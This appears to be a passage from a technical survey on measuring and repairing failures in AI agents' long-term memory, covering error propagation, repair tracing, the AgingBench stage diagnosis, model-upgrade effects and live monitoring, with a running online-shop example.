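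The direct evidence that errors in memory lead to further errors is weak. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if at least three test tasks had retrieved it and success was at least five points lower on those tasks than on the rest. They then checked whether rules written from runs that had used a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves. They were in most of the six settings, and the largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld.

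But the flags are noisy. An agent with stored rules succeeded on about 43% of tasks in that setting. At that rate, a rule that had no effect and came up in three tasks would get flagged about 60% of the time, because a flag requires only that fewer than two of those tasks succeed. Rules for hard tasks also get flagged more easily, as do later rules about the same tasks, even if no error passes from the earlier rules to the later ones. The paper gives no group sizes, says the link isn't causal, and notes that nobody has rechecked the totals against the detailed logs.

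A separate test used 30 tasks from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. The agent succeeded on 40% of them when given correct rules, 20% when given incorrect rules and 23% when given none. Compared with having no rules, it completed five more tasks with correct rules and about one fewer with incorrect rules. The researchers supplied all the rules, so the test doesn't show whether an error would recur.

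*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* shows that stored rules can deteriorate without any faulty runs. GPT-5.4 had solved 19 visual puzzles without memory. It then received correct solutions to the same puzzles and updated its rules after each one. By the tenth round it solved only 53% of them. When it wrote its rules from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. Repeated rewriting was enough to cause the damage, so a falling success rate doesn't by itself point to error reproduction. Performance also fell for GPT-5.5, a newer model that managed its own memory. It started at 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and had dropped to 68% by step 400.

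*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) reports the most extreme figure for self-written errors. With no attacker involved, false records came to make up 99% of an append-only store. After the first step, the agent wrote every false record itself, based on what it had read. This result makes the feedback loop more plausible, although a store that never deletes anything is the most favorable setting for it.

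Lee and colleagues keep the rules instead of discarding them. Their system, WikiTrace, links each rule to the run it came from, so that the agent can look up what happened. WikiTrace averaged 90.2% on eight test suites, compared with 87.0% for the same rules without the links and 79.5% for an agent without memory. Regression fell from 6.5% to 4.5% with the links.

These results don't contradict those for Anti-Persistence. WikiTrace wrote its rules once, from runs made without memory, and never updated them, so a faulty rule couldn't affect the runs used to write other rules. A shop could take the same precaution by drawing new rules only from runs in which the agent used no old ones, though it would have less material to learn from.

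An experiment on error reproduction would plant a faulty rule, let the agent work, delete the rule and have a model write new ones from the resulting runs. A control would do the same with runs made without the faulty rule. Then

reproduction effect = share of new rules with the fault after exposure − share in the control

The tester should follow a fault for several rounds. *KEEPER* (2026) does this for incorrect claims in a memory that a model keeps rewriting. It distinguishes claims that persist, claims that return after a correction, and claims that disappear without a correction.

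### Tracing what a faulty entry produced

The software can trace a bad rule to the rules derived from it, as PACMI does for facts, only if it records which entries were in context during each run and which runs each new rule came from. *MemTX* (2026) points out that a system can't repair a derivation that nobody recorded. Even with these records, the links show only that an entry was in the agent's context, not that it affected anything.

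Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, measure how much of the affected material stays in use after someone deletes or corrects its source:

leak = affected entries the agent can still retrieve ÷ all affected entries

The leak was 70–94% across six memory systems, including Mem0 and Graphiti. The MemoRepair system reduces it to 0%, but that follows from its design, because it withdraws everything affected before it starts repairs. It also needs complete records.

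A low leak isn't always the right target, since many descendants are still correct. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, built a simulated supply-chain assistant that stored yes-or-no conclusions. If a conclusion needs either of two facts and both were true, correcting one of them changes nothing. Only about a quarter of the conclusions downstream of a corrected fact needed repair. They therefore count

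repair coverage = wrong descendants the trace reaches ÷ all wrong descendants

A model that recorded only the facts it considered real support for a conclusion missed about half of all descendants in the longest chains, but its links still reached 95–100% of the wrong descendants. Random links of the same number and accuracy reached about two thirds of them. Leaving a wrong conclusion in the store after correcting its source cut accuracy from 99.6% to 90.7%. The researchers could compute which conclusions had become wrong because the assistant's conclusions followed fixed logic, whereas somebody would have to test a conclusion such as a rule about replacing lamps.

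A repair also has to last. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, start from a known faulty entry, trace what depended on it, keep anything with independent support and redo the steps that the answer needs. In 150 test cases this produced the right answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% when a model decided what to repair. They then asked the last question again with the repaired store. The failure came back in 26.6% of the recovered cases, against 12.1% for the other method. Combining the two figures reverses the order:

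lasting repair = recovery × (1 − recurrence)

| Method | Recovery | Recurrence | Lasting repair | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace and redo selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| A model decides what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Trace and redo every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |

These tests again concern mostly facts and preferences. For rules, a tester would also want to know how often the agent applies one where it doesn't belong:

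out-of-scope use = uses of a rule on tasks outside its conditions ÷ all uses of the rule

This rate can't be calculated from the 41 cases that Lee and colleagues found, because they counted only failures and an agent can misapply a rule and still succeed. Usefulness scores should also be reported with the share of entries that the agent has retrieved often enough to judge. Without that share, a shop can't tell whether the rules left after a clean-up have proved useful or have never been tried. Xiong and colleagues don't report how many of their runs reached five retrievals.

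## Finding which stage failed over a long deployment

When an agent gives wrong answers, a tester can narrow down which stage of its memory failed by replacing the stages with perfect versions, one after another, and noting when the answers become right. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark called AgingBench, which also tracks how answers get worse over many sessions.

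### Replacing one stage at a time

The agent answers the same questions under three conditions:

| Condition | Write | Retrieve | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | agent | agent | agent |
| P2 | agent | oracle | agent |
| P3 | oracle | oracle | agent |

P1 is the system as it is. In P2, the software ignores what the agent searches for and returns every entry in the agent's own store that contains the right value or a competing one. For Hanna's order, that means any entries with Station Road, Mill Lane or her brother's address. In P3, the software returns the original messages that stated those values. Neither oracle tells the agent which value is right. The differences in accuracy give three errors:

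retrieval error = P2 − P1

write error = P3 − P2

use error = 1 − P3

Suppose the shop's agent scores 0.55 in P1, 0.70 in P2 and 0.90 in P3. The retrieval error is 0.15, the write error 0.20 and the use error 0.10. They add up to 0.45, the share of questions the agent got wrong in P1. The write error is the largest, so the shop should look first at how the agent saves entries.

The use error is a lower bound because P3 gives the agent only clean evidence. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a condition that mixes the same evidence into the agent's P1 context. With clean evidence, the use error at session 50 was 2–3% for all six systems. With the evidence mixed into the P1 context, it was still 2% for plain retrieval, but 12% for LightMem and 20% for Mem0.

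### Why this is a diagnosis

Zhu and colleagues say that the three errors point to a stage worth repairing but don't divide up the causes exactly. One reason is that a fact can fail at two stages. Suppose the agent never saved Hanna's move, and its search would have missed the entry anyway. P2 fails and P3 succeeds, so the case counts as a write error, but better saving alone wouldn't fix the label. Repairing the write stage in the example above might therefore recover fewer than 20 points. To find out, the tester would need another condition, with perfect writing and the agent's own search.

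The stage a tester identifies as having failed also depends on which repair they try first. In one AgingBench history, the user's budget app works with ZephyrBank, while an app belonging to someone called Alex works with StarlingBank. When asked which bank the user's app works with, six of seven systems answered StarlingBank. Perfect retrieval corrected three of them, and the other three answered correctly only when given the original messages.

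Plain retrieval was one of the first three. Its search returned both banks but not the messages showing which app was Alex's. This counts as a retrieval error, although a more careful model might have noticed they were missing and searched again. Mem0, one of the other three, had saved "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without recording what "it" referred to, so retrieving that entry couldn't help.

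The P2 oracle searches for the exact text of a value. This works for AgingBench's invented names and numbers, but in the shop it would miss an entry that gives Hanna's address as "the flat above the bakery" and count the case as a write error. Plain retrieval is a check on the method, because it stores every message unchanged and should have a write error of zero.

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, used similar oracles and found that the weak stage depends on the design. Notes written by a model lost 80% of their accuracy deficit at the write stage, while a search over stored passages lost 81% of its deficit at retrieval. (In MINTEVAL, Lee and colleagues attribute a larger drop to building and searching the memory than to answering from it.)

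### A simulated deployment

AgingBench generates each history from a graph of facts. Each fact has a subject, a relation and a value, such as the user's library membership number, 46912. Some links connect successive versions of a fact, and others connect facts that are needed together to answer a question. The graph also contains competing facts, such as an uncle's membership number. Software computes the right answer for any session from the graph, so scoring doesn't require a language model as a judge.

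The main experiments use histories of 50 sessions, about 122,000 tokens long. Each history has 12 facts, each with 12 rivals, and three attributes that go through 24 versions. The software plants the facts in ordinary conversations during the first eight sessions and asks about them at ten points between sessions 8 and 50. Some further experiments run for 200 sessions. Zhu and colleagues tested ten memory systems and six models in six settings, such as software planning and a personal notebook. A strong model with the full history in context answered 99% of the questions correctly, so nearly all of them are answerable.

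They distinguish four kinds of decline:

| Decline | Measure |
|---|---|
| Compression: condensing or rewriting the memory loses facts | tested facts missing from the memory at session 50 ÷ all tested facts |
| Interference: rivals get in the way of facts still in the memory | accuracy at session 8 − accuracy at session 50, counting only facts in the memory at the time |
| Revision: the agent gives an old value | changed attributes answered with another version ÷ all changed attributes |
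| Maintenance: an event such as a change of model loses facts | share of stored facts kept without the event − share kept with it |

### What the memories lost

Half of the ten systems show the range. The first figure in each pair is for GPT-4o-mini, and the second is for the newer GPT-6-luna:

| System | Compression | Interference | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 0% / 0% | 37% / 37% | 57% / 54% |
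| MemoryOS | 0% / 0% | 35% / 22% | 87% / 85% |
| SimpleMem | 8% / 0% | 29% / 11% | 43% / 9% |
| Notes the model manages | 76% / 9% | 17% / 3% | 50% / 6% |
| Consolidating summary | 88% / 97% | 16% / 17% | 19% / 4% |

Plain retrieval lost no facts but returned an old value for more than half of the changed attributes. The consolidating summary, which keeps the latest session in full and condenses older ones into a summary limited to about 2% of their length, returned few old values but lost 88–97% of the facts. Its interference figure means little because so few facts were left to measure.

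Zhu and colleagues found that no system was best on all four measures, but the differences matter less with good models. With Claude Haiku 5.5, neither SimpleMem nor the self-managed notes lost more than 6% on any measure.

The revision figures also depend on how often facts change. With 24 versions in 50 sessions, each attribute changes about every other session. In the 200-session experiments, Zhu and colleagues varied the number of versions, with GPT-6-luna answering:

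| Versions | Current value, plain retrieval | Current value, full history | How many versions, full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97% | 94% | 92% |
| 10 | 96% | 97% | 61% |
| 20 | 53% | 94% | 17% |
| 30 | 32% | 83% | 6% |

Plain retrieval failed once a fact had more versions than one search returns. With fewer versions, the model could compare the dates and choose the newest. The 54–57% in the main table is therefore weak evidence about Hanna's address, which has changed once, and better evidence about a value such as a stock level that changes every few days. The last column shows that a model can miscount updates even when it is given all of them. If the shop needs such a count, its software should keep it.

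Some losses were sudden. One user mentioned a favorite cosmetics brand, VelvetEssence, in session 4. In a summary that GPT-6-luna rewrote after each session, the line about the brand moved from 40% of the way through the text to 93%. The summary then exceeded its word limit, the software cut off the end, and by session 35 the brand was gone. In notes managed by GPT-4o-mini, a single update after session 24 deleted 86 notes and left five. From session 35 on, the agent using those notes confidently named brands that other people liked. A tester who inspected the notes only up to session 20 would have found the user's brand still recorded.

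### What a stronger model repairs

A stronger model improves only the stages that it performs. These are the shares of fact questions answered correctly at session 50:

| Memory | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6-luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 8% | 94% | 97% |
| Notes the model manages | 19% | 87% | 92% |
| Plain retrieval | 58% | 62% | 69% |
| Consolidating summary | 7% | 2% | 8% |

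With the full history, the model has to find the right value itself, so a better model makes a very large difference. A better model also helps with self-managed notes, because the model decides what to write, change and delete. In plain retrieval, the model writes the queries and reads the results, but it sees only the messages that an embedding search returns. A shop with plain retrieval would therefore probably gain more from a better search than from a more expensive model. None of the three models could compensate for the consolidating summary's word limit.

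### Replacing the model that maintains the memory

A memory store can outlast several models. To measure the effect of replacing the model, Zhu and colleagues had a different one take over maintaining the memory at session 30. The original model kept answering the questions, and a second run without the replacement served as the control.

When GPT-6-luna took over notes from GPT-4o-mini, the notes kept 21 percentage points more of the stored facts than in the control. When GPT-4o-mini took over from GPT-6-luna, they kept 18 points fewer. A newer model can also lose more facts than an older one. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 30% of the facts when it maintained a consolidating summary by itself, while Haiku 5.5 lost 88%. When Haiku 5.5 took over a summary from Haiku 4.5, the loss rose by 64 points. How the incoming model rewrote a summary largely determined which facts survived.

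These effects vary widely between histories. When GPT-4o-mini took over a summary that GPT-6-luna had built, the average extra loss was 24 points, with a standard deviation of 50 across 18 histories. If the histories are independent, the 95% interval for that average runs from about −1 to 49 points.

Stores searched by retrieval lost at most 3 points, but the measure checks only whether a fact's text is still in the store. It doesn't test whether a new model understands old notes. Goyal and Ray tested that with two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and 48 invented histories. They calculate

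retained performance = accuracy with the inherited memory ÷ accuracy with a memory the new model wrote itself

Facts in fixed slots transferred almost perfectly between models. With free-form notes, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when the model changed in one direction and fell by 13.3 in the other. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes had kept 86% of the needed evidence and Llama's 65%, so the gain probably came from inheriting better notes. The average over both directions didn't pass the five-point threshold that Goyal and Ray had set in advance, but that average is of little use to a team switching models in only one direction.

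Changing the embedding model carries a different risk, because a team could easily mistake a half-finished update for a finished one with a disappointing result. Goyal and Ray's old and new versions both produce lists of 1,024 numbers, so the software accepts a mixture without an error message, although the two kinds of list aren't comparable. Re-embedding the whole store raised accuracy by 11.9 points, and re-embedding half of it raised accuracy by 5.0, slightly less than half the gain.

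Goyal and Ray also tried to repair inherited notes. Rewriting the notes without the original history did not restore 90% of the new model's own performance in any of the 48 histories. With the original history, repair succeeded in 34 of the 48 for one of the two directions. The shop should therefore keep its customers' original messages, even if the agent normally reads only a summary.

### Questions and tasks

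Most of these scores come from direct questions. Zhu and colleagues also turned their questions into tasks. For example, "Who is my current nutritionist?" became a request to draft an email to "my current nutritionist". They kept a task only if a model could complete it when given the evidence.

Zhu and colleagues found lower accuracy on tasks than on questions across the systems they tested. In systems that use retrieval, most of the additional errors came from the search, because a request for an email gives the agent less to search with. When the whole memory was in the prompt, the model more often overlooked a value that was there while writing. Most of the failed drafts looked complete, and only a minority of wrong replies asked the user for the missing fact. Zhu and colleagues treat scores on questions as a rough upper bound on reliability in use.

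*One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), which tests assistants that serve groups of people, checked whether 497 memories were recalled in answer to a direct question and then used in a task. Six memory systems recalled but didn't use 21–27% of the memories, compared with 11–16% for models given the full context. In 36% of these failures by the memory systems, the memory never reached the model during the task, while in the rest the model had it but didn't apply it.

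An oracle test, which gives the agent the information it needed, can sort such cases one at a time. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) takes 722 cases in which an agent with Mem0 could state a user's preference when asked but ignored it in a task. It first adds the original conversation to the context, and then the preference, such as "This user has a pollen allergy". If the agent succeeds with the conversation, the search had failed. If it succeeds only when given the preference, it had failed to extract the preference from the conversation. If it still fails, it could not apply the preference. A tester who copies this method should also rerun each failed case unchanged, because some will succeed the second time by chance and would otherwise count as search failures.

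As memory systems improve, a larger share of failures may come from agents not using evidence they have retrieved. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) found that such failures made up a larger share of the total in stronger systems, although failed retrieval remained the most common fault.

An agent may also never search its memory. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes a coding agent that made no memory calls in 114 turns, although it had four relevant notes in its store, a memory tool that worked and instructions to use it. The notes weren't essential, since all the graded runs passed their tests. In AgingBench, the oracle delivers its evidence through the search tool, so an agent that never searched would fail in all three conditions, and the benchmark would count the failure as a use error. AgingBench mostly avoids this case by reminding an agent to search if it tries to answer without doing so,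 but a live agent may get no reminder.

### Checking a live memory

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), which describes a memory system used in IBM's products, notes that production logs rarely provide a reliable verdict on each task. Asking a model to find the fault in the logs is not a dependable substitute. *MemDoctor* (2026) gave a model the full memory records for 215 wrong answers and asked which stage had failed. The model attributed 74% of the failures to the answer stage, and the resulting repairs recovered 32% of the failures, compared with 31% for answering again with more careful reasoning. Checking one stage at a time recovered 60%. All of these tests started from answers already known to be wrong, information that a live agent usually lacks.

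The shop has four better sources of evidence:

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Planted test facts | the stage at which a known fact failed | problems that occur only with real customers |
| Sampled audits | the share of entries that are false | facts the agent never saved |
| Replay of old queries | answers that changed after an update | errors present both before and after |
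| Outside records | entries that disagree with a trusted source | facts the source doesn't cover |

**Planted test facts** would come from invented customers. Some would move, and some would share a surname. Their messages would have to arrive through the ordinary inbox, or the test would skip the write stage. Every month, the shop would ask the agent for their labels without sending anything. Because the shop knows the answers, it can run P1, P2 and P3 on a copy of its live store. If all 100 invented customers get the right label, the true failure rate for such customers could still be as high as 3%, with 95% confidence.

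The nearest published example comes from GitHub (2026), in *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*. Before measuring the effect on developers, GitHub planted memory entries that contradicted the code in a set of repositories. It reports that the agents consistently found and corrected these entries, but doesn't say how many it planted. This tests how an agent reacts to false entries, while the shop's invented customers would test whether true entries survive.

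**Sampled audits** compare randomly chosen entries with the facts. If the shop checks 400 addresses and finds 5% wrong, the 95% interval is about 3–7%. The shop should draw the sample from the memory store, not the search log. According to *Causal Memory Policy*, ordinary retrieval never surfaced 54% of the entries that questions in LongMemEval required, so a log would contain no evidence about them. The shop should also sample customers' messages and check whether the agent saved what the customers said. If a customer never told the shop about a move, the outdated address isn't a memory failure, and *MemAudit* separates such cases before it counts memory failures.

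*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audits the memory stores of two real agent programs, Hermes and OpenJarvis, after feeding them prepared histories rather than histories from real use. Hermes kept an outdated value after 27–47% of revisions. When the programs stored a proposal that the user had never acknowledged, they recorded it as a confirmed fact 86–100% of the time. For example, if the shop's agent suggested delivery to a neighbor and Hanna didn't reply, it might record that she had agreed.

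**Replay** means rerunning old queries after changing the model, prompt or index. Du recommends tools that rerun a failed interaction with altered memory, and notes that research papers rarely discuss them. *Chronicle* (2026) describes software that records an agent's calls and can rerun some of them live while taking the results of the rest from the record. Its reruns aren't faithful for steps that read something outside the record, such as a database. A memory search is such a step, so the shop would have to save a copy of its memory store with each query.

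*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes replaying real investigations with a new model and the recorded tool outputs. If those outputs include the memory search results, the replay tests only the use stage. Either way, a changed answer may be an improvement, so somebody has to judge the differences.

**Outside records** are the best documented of the four in a live product. Each entry in Copilot's memory cites the lines of code that support it. Before applying an entry, the agent is supposed to check those lines and save a corrected version if they contradict the entry. GitHub's documentation describes the same check against the current branch, and the preview that GitHub (2026) announced in January also deletes entries after 28 days. Code is an unusually good outside record because most claims about it can be checked by reading it. The shop has only partial outside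 records, such as returned parcels and the courier's delivery confirmations.

GitHub also found that developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had the memory and 83% when it didn't, a highly significant difference. This is rare evidence that a memory helped people in their ordinary work. The comparison doesn't show how many entries were out of date, or how much better the agent would have done without the outdated ones.

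### A memory monitored for two months

*Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) reports on a coding agent's memory in one software project. The project began in January 2026, and the monitoring covers 2 July to 30 August. The software runs eleven checks at the start of every session, including whether the index is up to date and whether the embedding server responds.

In those two months, the memory's small helper programs ran 78,933 times and recorded 85 failures, 84 of them in the first three weeks. Most came from faults such as text-encoding errors and locked databases. The monitoring also revealed a backup embedding model that could never have worked, because it produced 768 numbers where the index needed 1,024. It only delayed the agent whenever the main model failed.

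Such checks can quickly reveal that a search has stopped working. They don't show whether the entries are true, and all eleven could pass while the shop's store held Hanna's old address. Helwig's evidence on content is thinner. The software extracted 340 past decisions and dead ends, and 106 of them survived a review. The agent usually did this review, and a person then checked the results in batches. Over ten days, the memory interrupted real work with three reminders, and Helwig judged all three relevant. That result is compatible with a true relevance rate as low as 29%.

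### Simulated sessions and real months

The number of sessions in a test is a poor guide to the length of deployment it represents. Helwig counted 90 session boundaries in two months of one project, and at that rate AgingBench's 200 sessions would take more than four months. A shop's agent with 50 conversations a day would reach 200 in four days.

In a real deployment, several things also change at once. AgingBench introduces its facts early, spaces the updates evenly and replaces one model at a known session. In the shop, the model, the search software and the staff's habits might all change in the same quarter, while some customers move without telling the shop. Zhu and colleagues chose a simulation because these effects are hard to separate in production records, and they leave open whether the same declines appear in real use. Deng and Sinchaisri also acknowledge that neither of the public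 collections they used represents a real person's memory store.

Reports from real use cover long periods but lack controls. *Memory as Infrastructure* covers one project with one human operator and no comparison period. *Springdrift* (2026) reports on a 23-day deployment, with the agent operating on 19 of those days, and describes its own evidence as limited. Neither gives an accuracy curve like AgingBench's.

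Helwig has published a preregistered plan for a controlled test that would turn the reminders off for 14 days and count how often the agent starts to build something that already exists. Helwig would take the result as support for the reminders if this happens at least twice in that period and less often in the 14 days before. If the reminders made no difference and such incidents occurred once a fortnight on average, the result would still meet this criterion about 21% of the time. A convincing result would need a longer test or more projects.
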